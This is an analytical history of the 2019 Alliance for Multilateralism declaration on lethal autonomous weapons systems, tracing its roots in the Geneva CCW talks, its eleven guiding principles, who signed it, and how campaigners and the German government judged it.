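# The Alliance for Multilateralism's 2019 declaration on lethal autonomous weapons systems

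## The Geneva talks and the Franco-German plan, 2013 to August 2019

On 26 September 2019, in the opening week of the UN General Assembly in New York, foreign ministers from dozens of countries endorsed a declaration on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which campaigners call "killer robots". France and Germany had convened them as the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal network of states that the two governments had announced that April. The declaration is a few paragraphs long and creates no legal obligations. Its content came from talks in Geneva, where diplomats had been discussing these weapons since 2014. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding declaration there in 2017 but failed to get one.

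### The weapons and the convention

LAWS are most commonly described as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have never agreed on a definition, though the US Defense Department has used nearly this wording since 2012, as Alwardt and Polle note in *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018). They also wrote that, by general understanding, no fully autonomous weapon yet existed, although missile defences and some other modern systems already performed single functions automatically.

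Whether autonomous weapons are a present or a distant problem depends on how they are defined. In 2018 delegates in Geneva heard about an anti-tank artillery weapon that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a human chooses only the target area. The munitions scan the ground with heat and radar sensors and strike if they detect a target, and nobody can call them off after release. Russia wanted to keep existing systems out of the discussion. Germany offered a definition that included the capacity to learn and even self-awareness. Marius Pletsch, a campaigner writing for the German antimilitarist association Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2019), thought this definition highly problematic. He argued that because such weapons are a distant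 prospect, the definition makes the matter look much less urgent and clears the systems that Germany plans to build with its European partners.

Much of the dispute concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. Critics doubt that a machine can make such judgements and ask who would be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Russia and the United States argued that autonomy could improve compliance, for example by making the use of force more precise, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, their account of the 2019 talks.

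The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that may cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It had 125 member states in 2019. Its protocols contain the specific rules, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers (1995) and the clearance of explosive remnants of war (2003). Supporters of a ban on LAWS often cite the laser protocol because it was a pre-emptive ban.

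The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement that the majority wants. Human Rights Watch complains in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) that the result is often the lowest common denominator. Scheduling also requires consensus. For 2019 the member states cut formal talks on LAWS from ten days to seven at Russia's insistence, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The chair made up the difference with three days of informal sessions, but these had no interpreters, and Pletsch notes that small delegations struggled to afford them.

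The consensus rule still has some merit. Any protocol that is adopted has the consent of the military powers taking part, and Pletsch grants that the convention can also bring a problem to the notice of governments that later act elsewhere. That has happened twice. When the CCW's rules on anti-personnel mines proved too weak for many states, a group including Canada, Belgium and Germany pursued a separate ban treaty. After the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, Norway led the effort for a separate treaty banning them.

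France and Germany had been closely involved in the LAWS talks from the start. France held the CCW presidency in November 2013, when the member states decided to take up the subject, and chaired the first informal meeting in May 2014. Germany chaired the meetings of 2015 and 2016. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) reproduces the states' December 2016 decision to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all CCW members. The GGE's mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe it as purposefully broad, since governments still disagreed about what the problem was. The group can only make recommendations to the annual meeting of CCW states, which makes the decisions, and both bodies need consensus.

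The GGE's first session, planned for April 2017, took place in November because member states had not paid their dues. Mary Wareham (2018) writes in *Report on Activities* that Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. Her reports are detailed but partisan, since she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2013 to seek a ban treaty.

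### A treaty, a declaration or neither

By 2018 delegates were arguing about what kind of document, if any, the talks should produce. A legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one, obliges the states that join it. A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal obligations, though a government that ignores one may suffer embarrassment.

The Campaign counted 29 states in favour of a ban treaty in September 2019. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) lists the states by date, from Pakistan in May 2013 to Jordan on 21 August 2019. The count includes China, which wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. The Non-Aligned Movement, with well over 100 member states, had also called collectively for a binding instrument with "prohibitions and regulations", but most of its members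 had not individually asked for a ban.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted such a treaty to secure "meaningful human control", which requires that a person understand, and be able to direct or stop, each use of force. In the Campaign's *New Treaty Needed to Ban Killer Robots* (2018), Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 said that this requires predictable technology, relevant information for the user, and a chance for timely human judgement and intervention. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed that the GGE negotiate a treaty to ensure this control over the "critical functions" of LAWS, which in these talks means selecting and engaging targets.

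About a dozen other states did not want new law. The Campaign's list of October 2019 names eight: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia and the United States said that existing IHL was sufficient and called a treaty premature. Five of the eight are also among the six countries that Human Rights Watch named as investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and the sixth is China. Almost every state with a large stake in the technology opposed a treaty, and any one of them could block it, so the count of 29 is a poor measure of how close a treaty was.

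France and Germany took a middle course, but they started from different positions. Germany's 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and set the goal of banning them worldwide. That September, Foreign Minister Heiko Maas asked the General Assembly to support Germany's initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons. In Geneva, however, German officials never backed proposals to open treaty negotiations, and Germany appears on neither of the Campaign's two lists.

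In April 2018, France joined Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in explicitly rejecting negotiations on new law, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). A year later, French defence minister Florence Parly rejected calls for a ban but said France would never entrust "the decision of life or death" to a fully autonomous machine.

According to *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, Germany settled for less than its stated goal largely because it wanted to be a good partner to France, which would not support a full ban. Both governments could sign a declaration as a "first step". Pletsch is more critical, arguing that Germany publicly presented itself as a leader of the movement while slowing progress in Geneva.

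### The Franco-German proposals of 2017 and 2018

France and Germany presented their plan at the GGE's first session in November 2017, in a working paper titled "For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts" (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Their main proposal was a political declaration. States would declare that "ultimate decisions" about lethal force belong to humans, who should also keep "sufficient control" over their weapons, according to wording quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

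The declaration was meant to be followed by a code of conduct, also non-binding, and further confidence-building measures, such as sharing information to reduce suspicion between governments. The plan also included a way to monitor the technology. A later Franco-German paper, which the United Nations (2021) circulated, describes this as a committee of technical experts within the CCW and traces it to the proposal of November 2017.

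The plan did not prohibit any weapons or define "sufficient control", and both governments told the November session that a prohibition would be premature. Still, it would have put on record a principle about human decisions over lethal force, and some supporters valued it as progress towards a treaty. Luxembourg said in April 2018 that a declaration should be "a first step, and not an end in itself".

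The proposal's support came mostly from Europe. The EU, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland backed it in 2017. When France and Germany developed it in a joint statement on 9 April 2018, Bulgaria and Luxembourg also backed it and Italy showed interest, according to Pytlak's (2018) report from the meeting, *One coin, two sides*. Argentina thought a declaration could be a "short-term option", alongside a list of best practices. Switzerland, which had the fullest ideas about the content, suggested a working definition of autonomous weapons, a shared understanding of autonomy in the targeting process, and commitments to retain a necessary level of human control and to review new weapons for their legality.

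France and Germany proposed their plan as a compromise between a treaty and no agreement, but the states that preferred no agreement gave very little ground. In November 2017, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even discussing politically binding measures. In April 2018, the United States repeated that it would not support negotiating either a political or a legal document. Under the consensus rule, states that wanted no agreement could block one.

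In August 2018 Germany made a smaller request, that the GGE's mandate for 2019 include "a focus on exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". This wording would not have committed states to a treaty or even a declaration. The request also failed, as did one from Austria, Brazil and Chile for treaty negotiations. According to *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (Surber, 2018), the session ran past one in the morning and ended with only an extension of the existing mandate.

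### From ten principles to eleven

The August 2018 session did produce a list of ten "possible guiding principles" on which nobody disagreed, such as the full application of IHL to LAWS and the need to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The delegates affirmed the list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and some called it an "early harvest".

Delegations found it much harder to agree on what humans must do. The chair in 2018, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, had arranged the delegations' terms in columns, with four verbs (from "maintaining" to "preserving"), six qualifiers (among them "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient") and eight nouns to go with "human" (such as "control", "judgment" and "supervision"), which made 192 possible phrases. The choice mattered to governments because "control" suggests that someone can intervene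 in an attack, whereas a commander's decision to launch the weapon could satisfy "judgment", the term the United States preferred.

In March 2019 the GGE dropped the word "possible" from the title of its list of principles, according to the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2019). At the short session of 20 and 21 August it added one principle, which became paragraph (c) and moved the later ones down a letter. Article 36 (2019) notes that this was the only paragraph added to the 2018 text. Under principle (c), "human–machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, but no particular degree of human control is required. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin see the principle as reflecting the growing attention to human control. But at the same session the United States had "human control" removed from the group's report as a stand-alone phrase, over objections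 from Brazil and others. Pletsch, who was present, writes that the American delegation made its support for the whole report conditional on the removal.

The group recommended that the CCW states endorse all eleven principles at their November meeting. It also proposed two more years of work on the legal, technological and military aspects, leading up to the CCW's review conference in 2021. That work would support the "clarification" and "consideration" of a "normative and operational framework", wording that leaves open whether the result is a treaty or a set of guidelines. The delegates could not agree on whether to add the word "development". *Convergence* (2019), a survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that they left it in brackets, to be decided in November. Without that word, the group would have had no clear task of producing a framework. The delegates also left open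 the number of meeting days for the two years. Russia wanted twenty and most delegations wanted thirty.

By then the Franco-German declaration had lost momentum in Geneva, and Pletsch had the impression that its sponsors were no longer pushing it hard. It was still an option, though in a somewhat different form from that of 2017. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists, among the options that delegations raised, a declaration of non-binding commitments "possibly based on the Guiding Principles". A declaration based on those principles would need no new agreement on human control, because the states had already accepted every sentence in them.

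### The Alliance for Multilateralism

The forum for such a text came from outside arms control. On 2 April 2019 Maas and his French counterpart, Jean-Yves Le Drian, announced in New York that they would launch an Alliance for Multilateralism at the General Assembly in September. Maas had been pursuing the idea since 2018. *France, Germany seek to boost multilateralism* (2019), an AFP report in Business Standard, describes the background as the Trump administration's retreat from international agreements and its cuts to UN funding. Le Drian warned of the "deconstruction of our multilateral edifice". Both ministers denied that the project was directed against the United States, and Maas said he would be happy to see the country join, provided that members committed to a rules-based international order.

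Le Drian wanted to show that supporters of the UN were still a majority, though a long-silent one. He described the Alliance as "a flexible and agile network of states" that would back initiatives and build coalitions, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Alliance for Multilateralism to be launched at the UN in September* (2019). The Alliance had no charter or fixed membership, and governments could support one initiative and stay away from the next. Unlike in the CCW, a government that disliked a text could decline to sign it but could not stop the others.

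The governments at the preparatory meeting in New York disagreed about lethal autonomous weapons. Argentina and Mexico wanted a ban. Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom also attended, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed them as opposed to any new law.

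## The text and its signatories, 26 September 2019

### The meeting in New York

The Alliance for Multilateralism held its first ministerial meeting at the UN in New York on 26 September 2019. Maas and Le Drian hosted it, and Terje Rød-Larsen, president of the International Peace Institute, moderated. Foreign ministers from about 50 countries attended, by the institute's count, including those of Canada, Chile, Ghana, Mexico and Singapore.

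Autonomous weapons were the subject of one of six initiatives, and Democracy Without Borders' *The Alliance for Multilateralism* (2019) traces all six to earlier work. France had launched a call for security in cyberspace in 2018, and the two hosts had launched a humanitarian appeal in April 2019. A partnership on information and democracy drew on a proposal by Reporters Without Borders. The G7 had endorsed a gender initiative in August 2019, and a joint position on climate and security came from a group founded by Germany and Nauru. The sixth initiative was a call to support the guiding principles on LAWS. Andreas Bummel, its author, thought all six deserved support but had the impression that French and German officials had simply combined existing projects. That description largely fits the weapons declaration. Its four paragraphs were new, but the eleven principles that make up most of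 its length came from Geneva, where delegates had agreed on ten of them in 2018 and the other one five weeks before the meeting.

The hosts hardly mentioned weapons in their speeches. Maas (2019), in *Statement by Foreign Minister Maas at the event “Alliance for Multilateralism”*, referred to them only when he spoke of adapting the international order to new developments, "from new weapons systems to the digital revolution". He spoke in most detail about the humanitarian appeal. Governments that joined it would spread knowledge of IHL, support people who negotiate access for aid, and better protect humanitarian workers. Le Drian (2019), in *Alliance pour le Multilatéralisme*, presented the same appeal and did not mention autonomous weapons.

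According to the European External Action Service's *Alliance for Multilateralism to promote global cooperation* (2019), Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, announced that the EU had joined the Alliance and offered it the help of her Global Tech Panel, a group of technology leaders whose advice on LAWS she praised. The service's *EU pushes for global cooperation on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the panel had met three days earlier to discuss these weapons.

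### The four paragraphs

In the first paragraph of its declaration, the Alliance for Multilateralism "calls on states to actively sustain" the role of arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. The paragraph does not mention autonomous weapons.

The second paragraph cites the speed of progress in artificial intelligence and calls on states to pay particular attention to the "possible challenges" of future weapons with autonomous functions. It says the production, use and transfer of such weapons should be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". The declaration does not explain "state-control", but the phrase most naturally means that governments should keep control of these weapons. A government could do that even if no person supervised a weapon's attacks, so state control does not guarantee human control. The paragraph also covers only future weapons, so it would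 exclude the anti-tank munition that delegates had discussed in Geneva in 2018, which was already in service.

In the third paragraph, the ministers call on states to help with the "clarification and development" of a normative and operational framework for LAWS, which they want to be "effective and comprehensive". The work would stay with the GGE in Geneva. In August, the GGE had left "development" in brackets because it could not agree on the word. By including it, the ministers took a position on a question that the CCW states still had to settle in November. This is where the declaration most clearly went beyond the Geneva consensus, though not very far, since a government could still sign whether it wanted the framework to be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

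The fourth paragraph, on the principles, uses a weaker verb. The ministers "encourage" states to promote the "worldwide application" of all eleven and to work on their "further elaboration and expansion". "Worldwide" matters because many countries are outside the CCW. Ghana, whose minister was photographed with the hosts, was one of them.

The four paragraphs contain no ban, call for a treaty, or definition of LAWS. They set no deadline, although the GGE was already working towards the 2021 review conference. They do not mention "meaningful human control" or refer to human control over weapons in any other words. France and Germany had gone further in their 2017 proposal, but its wording on "ultimate decisions" and "sufficient control" was gone by 2019, along with the code of conduct and the committee of technical experts.

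The ministers also made no commitments of their own. They addressed every request to "states" in general, and no sentence begins with "we will", so a government could sign the weapons declaration without changing any policy, budget or weapons programme. By contrast, Maas told ministers that joining the humanitarian appeal presented at the same meeting implied "taking practical measures".

### The eleven principles

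The list of principles opens with a paragraph taken from the Geneva text. It states that international law, in particular the UN Charter and IHL, and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the GGE's continued work. It also notes that the new technologies pose potential challenges to IHL and that the GGE affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

"Without prejudice" is a standard legal reservation that lets a government accept a text without giving up any position it may want to take later. Austria could endorse the principles and still demand a treaty, while the United States could endorse them and still argue that existing law was enough. The reservation made agreement much easier, but as a result one can infer little from a state's support for the principles about what it would accept as a final result.

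The opening also shows that the GGE framed the principles as guidance for its further work, not as the product of that work, as Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) points out. The Alliance therefore wanted states to apply worldwide a text that diplomats had written mainly to guide their own talks.

Principles (a) and (h) concern existing law. Under (a), IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons, including the potential development and use of LAWS. According to the organisation Article 36, no state had disputed this in Geneva. IHL governs armed conflict, so the principle does not cover, for example, a police force's use of an autonomous weapon in peacetime. The list does not mention human rights law, which would govern that case.

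Principle (h) invites states to consider how the new technologies could help in "upholding compliance with IHL", an argument familiar from the Geneva talks. It does not require evidence that a particular weapon improves compliance. The advocacy group Article 36 attributes the principle mainly to the United States.

Three of the eleven principles, (b), (c) and (d), concern human responsibility. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". If an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, a commander cannot escape responsibility by saying that the machine made the choice. States should consider this responsibility across a weapon's "entire life cycle", so it extends to the people who design, test and buy the weapon as well as those who use it.

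Under principle (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". This is the only place in the list where the word "control" refers to control by humans. "Command and control" is the ordinary military term for commanders' authority over their forces, and a weapon can be under a chain of command even if nobody can stop it after launch.

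Principle (c), added in August 2019, comes closest to addressing what a person must do. Under this principle, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of the technology complies with international law. The interaction can take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. To decide how much of it is needed, and of what quality, states should consider factors such as the "operational context" and the capabilities of the weapon as a whole. On this view, a missile defence on a ship in open water might need less supervision than a weapon that searches for targets in a town.

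The principle does not specify how much less. Article 36 notes that "operational context" could mean the circumstances of a particular attack or merely the fact that a system will be used at sea. In a 2021 paper for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons*, Bolton, Byrne and colleagues observe that states chose "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction" over the clearer standard of meaningful human control.

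Principle (c) of the September declaration covers the "potential use of emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, while the version that the CCW states adopted in November covers the potential use of "weapons systems based on" those technologies. Read literally, the September wording is a little broader, since it could include software that helps a person choose targets but is not part of a weapon. Nobody seems to have considered the change important, and Article 36 treated the two lists as the same.

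Principle (e) concerns legal reviews of weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified. The principle applies "in accordance with States' obligations". The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article, reads this wording as avoiding any suggestion that the full duty binds states that have not joined the treaty. The principle does not require governments to publish their reviews or show them to anyone else.

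Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks that the weapons will spread or that terrorist groups will obtain them. Under principle (g), risk assessments and measures to reduce risk should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of new technologies in "any weapons systems", autonomous or not. Neither principle describes a risk serious enough that a state should abandon a weapon.

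The last three principles, (i), (j) and (k), set limits on the talks and are addressed to diplomats and policymakers. Under principle (i), they should not anthropomorphise the technology, that is, treat machines as people. Article 36 cites as an example the common claim that autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality. That rule binds human beings, who have to apply it themselves whatever weapon they use. According to *Moving Beyond the 11 Guiding Principles to a Multilateral Instrument* (Lehmann, 2020), experts who met in September 2020 made a different complaint, that governments which oppose only self-aware "Terminator" robots draw attention away from real weapons. Germany's earlier definition of LAWS, which included self-awareness, was open to this complaint.

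Under principle (j), the CCW talks and any resulting measures should not hamper progress in peaceful autonomous technologies or access to them. Principle (k) describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the issue, one that seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. In their third paragraph, the ministers sent the work to the CCW, and so kept it under the consensus rule, although principle (k) does not call the CCW the only possible forum.

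Only three of the principles, (b), (d) and (e), use the word "must", and (e) repeats an existing treaty duty. Most of the others set out what states "should" do or consider.

### Who signed

It is uncertain how many governments endorsed the declaration, as its text ends with principle (k) and has no names below it. The day before the meeting, Maas told the General Assembly in *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the General Debate* that more than 50 of his colleagues would come. In November, the German Federal Foreign Office reported in *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019) that more than 50 had attended and that "ministers signed a joint declaration", without saying how many. Attendance is a poor guide to the number of signatories because Maas had told the ministers at the meeting that each would "have an opportunity to sign up" to the initiatives, so a minister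 could attend and sign some of them or none.

The signature counts come from two groups. The first is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, which shared a coordinator, Mary Wareham, and so are not independent of each other. On the day of the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Ban Treaty Only Credible Solution* (2019) and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (2019) both reported "dozens" of endorsements. A few weeks later, the Campaign's *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) reported more cautiously that "at least 16 foreign ministers" had accepted the hosts' invitation to co-sign, which makes at least 18 with the hosts. In February 2020 Wareham went back to "dozens".

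The second group is the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Lehmann, who worked in its New York office, wrote in September 2020 that "some 40" UN members belonging to the Alliance were championing the principles. He also co-wrote the foundation's 2021 paper, which repeats the figure and cites a German Foreign Office page called "Six initiatives for multilateralism". The figure may well have an official origin, since a German minister of state and a senior arms-control official took part in the discussions that Lehmann summarised. Bolton and colleagues add that 20 of the supporting countries had also called for a ban. They almost certainly worked from a list of names, though they did not print one. However, a country could have championed the principles without signing the declaration.

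The two counts are compatible because "at least 16" is a minimum and governments may have joined after the meeting. A total of about 40 signatories is plausible, but 18 is the safer figure. There is no good reason to count all of the roughly 50 ministers who attended as signatories.

These accounts name only five endorsing countries. Wareham lists Canada, Chile, France, Germany and Mexico, all of which had ministers in the photograph from the meeting. At the time, Chile and Mexico wanted a ban treaty and France opposed one. Canada had not supported treaty negotiations, although that December its prime minister told his foreign minister to promote international efforts towards a ban, according to Human Rights Watch. Bulgaria may also have signed, but the evidence is slight. In October it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it sought a framework on the "production, use, and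 transfer" of LAWS, and the declaration also uses those three words together.

France is the only permanent member of the Security Council among the five. Nothing indicates that the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, Israel or South Korea signed. Ten days before the meeting, Kaplan and Keijzer (2019) reported that Canada, Japan and, to their surprise, China had agreed to take part in the Alliance, but this is not evidence that China signed the declaration.

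Russia, China and the United States had all joined the consensus on the principles in Geneva in August, so a missing signature does not show that a government rejected them. The declaration's support for the "development" of a framework was more contentious.

### What France and Germany wanted

The Alliance had a much broader purpose than arms control. In a February 2019 newspaper article quoted by Reiter (2021), Maas and Le Drian warned that some powers were undermining the rules-based order, and proposed "a global network of like-minded states" to stabilise it. The hosts therefore needed initiatives that many governments could support, and the eleven principles were a safe choice because they had already passed by consensus.

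Germany's immediate aim on autonomous weapons was to help the principles through the CCW's annual meeting in November, where any member could still have blocked them. The German Federal Foreign Office says that Maas put the subject on the agenda in New York to help the Geneva negotiations along, and that the ministers signed "in support of both the guiding principles and constructive continuation" of those talks. German diplomats made the same case at the General Assembly in October. They stressed that the GGE was recommending action by CCW states for the first time, and said the principles would "fulfill an important guiding function". After the November decision, Maas thanked the countries that had "joined our appeal".

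The German Federal Foreign Office said that Germany's long-term aim was "a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". It also said that the principles contained many of the proposals in the draft political declaration that France and Germany had submitted in 2018, which helps to explain why Germany promoted the principles as a German achievement.

French officials described the goal in more modest terms. *The Alliance for Multilateralism* (2020), from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, lists the initiative as "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)". At the General Assembly in October 2019, France welcomed the principles as a guide to the "development and use" of autonomous weapons and looked forward to substantial progress through a "structured process", but did not mention a ban.

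## How arms-control advocates judged it, 2019 to early 2021

Campaigners had wanted more than a non-binding declaration well before the ministers met in New York. In March 2019 Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, and other activists urged Germany to lead an international campaign for a ban. "You cannot lead from the rear," she told reporters, according to Reuters (2019). When the declaration came six months later, campaigners welcomed the attention it brought the issue but thought the text was weak.

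### "Unambitious" and "ambiguous"

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*, a statement on the declaration, contains both praise and criticism. The organisation said that no "such high-level group" had acknowledged the threat before, and that the issue was moving quickly up the diplomatic agenda. Individual leaders had already raised it, including Maas and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in 2018, so what was new was the number of ministers. Wareham called the declaration "yet another step down the path leading to the inevitable treaty". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also saw "a desire for progress", but asked ministers to be "much bolder" and open negotiations.

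Human Rights Watch called the text "unambitious" because it fell far short of a ban treaty. It was judging the declaration by its own goal, which France did not share. By October the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had a fairly specific treaty in mind, and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign described it to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The treaty would apply to all weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor inputs, prohibit those that do not allow meaningful human control, and impose obligations on the use of the rest.

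The complaint that the text was "ambiguous" concerned the "normative framework" that the ministers asked states to develop. One can agree with the complaint without wanting a ban, because a norm is a standard of behaviour that may or may not be law. Human Rights Watch pointed out that some governments took the phrase to mean guidelines that would leave existing law unchanged, while others took it to mean a new treaty to prohibit or restrict LAWS.

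Governments differed widely in their speeches that October, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots collected. Australia wanted the CCW to work out additional guiding principles. Brazil regretted that the GGE's August report had not given a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, but hoped that talks on a "possible regulatory framework" would bring agreement closer. Finland wanted an "effective normative framework" that all parties could adopt by consensus, and left its legal form open.

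The ministers had taken the phrase from Geneva, where campaigners already disliked it. Commenting on a draft of the GGE's 2019 report, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had called the recommendation to work on "normative and operational frameworks" unambitious because it did not explicitly call for a binding instrument. The Campaign granted that "constructive ambiguity may aid diplomacy" but feared two more years of talk without action. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, who were not campaigning for a treaty, also write that the chair's recommendations were deliberately broad, to accommodate the range of views.

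The consensus rule gave diplomats in Geneva a good reason to be vague, but it did not apply in New York. France and Germany could have told the ministers which kind of framework they wanted, though they would probably have lost some signatures. Pletsch suspected that Germany preferred not to choose. In his article for Informationsstelle Militarisierung, he called "normative framework" an empty formula that could mean everything or nothing, and thought the German government was more likely aiming for nothing. He was responding to a German official's praise for the August talks, but his objection applies equally to the declaration.

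In the same October speech, Kosmyna used the Campaign's best-known phrase, calling commitments to "vague 'normative frameworks'" and additional guiding principles "a form of diplomatic treading water". The declaration asked for both. Yet she also cited the ministers' initiative as a sign of strong agreement on retaining meaningful human control. This overstates the declaration, which does not require such control.

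Wareham applied the criticism to the declaration more directly on 14 November, when she delivered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons annual meeting* (2019). "With the political declaration behind us, we ask: what's next?" she said, and repeated the charge of treading water. She then asked delegates whether their talks were meant to legitimise killer robots, because it increasingly looked that way to the Campaign.

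### Article 36 on the principles

Richard Moyes wrote a more detailed criticism for Article 36 in November 2019, though only a few lines of it were about the declaration itself. France and Germany had said they would work for a political declaration, and by calling the principles one, they could argue that they had kept their word, although "the content of the text remains the same".

This is largely fair. The two governments had been open about wanting a declaration built on the principles, and they proposed one in Geneva in 2019. But according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, that declaration would have contained politically binding commitments and might have led to a code of conduct. The ministers in New York made no commitments. Other supporters of a political declaration do not seem to have considered the matter settled, since Wareham reports that Ireland, Italy and Switzerland were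 still asking for one in Geneva that November. However, Moyes reprinted the four new paragraphs in a note without analysing them. They include the call to develop a framework, which was more than the GGE had agreed to in August.

Most of Moyes's commentary concerns the principles. He thought that principle (a), on the full application of IHL, added nothing. He suggested that states kept repeating it perhaps because they were relieved to have something "straightforward and incontestable" to put in their speeches. Dwelling on it also let diplomats avoid the harder question of where IHL stops and human rights law takes over. Principle (a) omits human rights law, but principles (c) and (d) refer to "applicable international law", which can include it, and Moyes accepted that this wording in (d) is right. He was concerned that the text steers attention towards armed conflict and away from uses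 such as policing.

He thought better of principle (c), on human-machine interaction, which links what people do with a weapon to compliance with the law and recognises that both the technology and the circumstances matter. But it gives little guidance on how to keep control, so he considered it useful "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), a humanitarian organisation that also wanted states to address the legal and ethical issues, was more favourable, telling the November meeting that it welcomed the additional principle and the progress made that year.

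Moyes's discussion of principle (d) separates accountability from responsibility. An army can always make a commander accountable for a weapon by placing it under that commander's authority. If the weapon then searches a large area for hours and destroys a bus, the commander must answer for the attack, but may have had no reasonable way to foresee or prevent it. Moyes accepted that (d) answers the claim that autonomous weapons must leave an accountability gap, since any such gap would come from the way people organise their forces. But he feared that armies would gradually get used to authorising weapons with too much scope for action, until no one was really accountable or responsible.

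Under principle (h), states should consider using the technology in "upholding compliance with IHL". Moyes objected that commanders can already comply with the law, because they can always call off an attack or decide not to launch it. If they need new technology to comply, they must be breaking the law now, which the governments promoting the principle would not usually admit. The word "upholding" lets those governments avoid the problem by implying that current and future practice are both lawful. Moyes did not deny that some new weapons might put civilians at less risk than existing ones, but he would have preferred a plain comparison of the risks from each.

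He found more promise in principle (g), on risk assessments, although it is not specific to autonomy. Its wording is loose enough that governments could use it to examine harms that IHL does not cover, such as the cumulative effects of using a type of weapon over many attacks.

Moyes noticed that in principle (k) diplomats had called the CCW "an appropriate framework" and not "the" appropriate one. He wrote that states can weigh military and humanitarian considerations in any forum, and that whether the CCW's way of working could produce a meaningful result was "a very different question". Finland, by contrast, had called the Geneva group "the only game in town".

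### The German government's case

Maas made much larger claims for the principles on 15 November 2019, when the CCW states adopted them. In a statement from the German Federal Foreign Office, he said that governments had for the first time reached a "broad international consensus on red lines" for autonomous functions in weapons, and that this brought Germany "a big step closer" to its goal of a worldwide ban. He added that the goal was still far off and that the principles were a foundation for regulation.

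The principles contain very few red lines, meaning limits that states must not cross. None rules out a type of weapon, a type of target or a way of attacking. Principle (b) comes closest, because a state would violate it by using a weapon for which no human was responsible. But a government could claim to satisfy it by naming a responsible officer, however little control that officer had. Principle (e) requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be illegal under existing law, but it adds no prohibition of its own.

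Maas's broader point has some independent support. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin conclude that between 2017 and 2019 states came to agree that autonomy in weapon systems "cannot be unlimited". They also report that states could not agree on the type and degree of human control needed, which left the limit undefined.

The phrase "politically binding" comes from the ministry's background note to the statement, which calls the principles the "first politically binding regulations". The term normally means that governments have made a commitment without accepting a legal duty. It poorly describes a text that governments affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". According to Wareham, Russia and the United States were still opposing both a binding instrument and political measures at that same meeting. They would hardly have joined the consensus on the principles if they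 had thought them politically binding.

Other descriptions in the note are also generous. It lists "human control in chains of command" among the key aspects of the principles, but principle (d) calls only for an ordinary military chain of command. It also credits the agreement to "125 participants", which is the convention's whole membership, but Wareham's report lists 83 member states as present.

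The ministry was unusually clear about the point Human Rights Watch had found ambiguous. It expected the framework to consist of a final list of the guiding principles and "operational guidelines" on legal, military and technological aspects. The German government therefore seems to have expected guidelines from the next stage of the talks, even though its declared aim was a ban.

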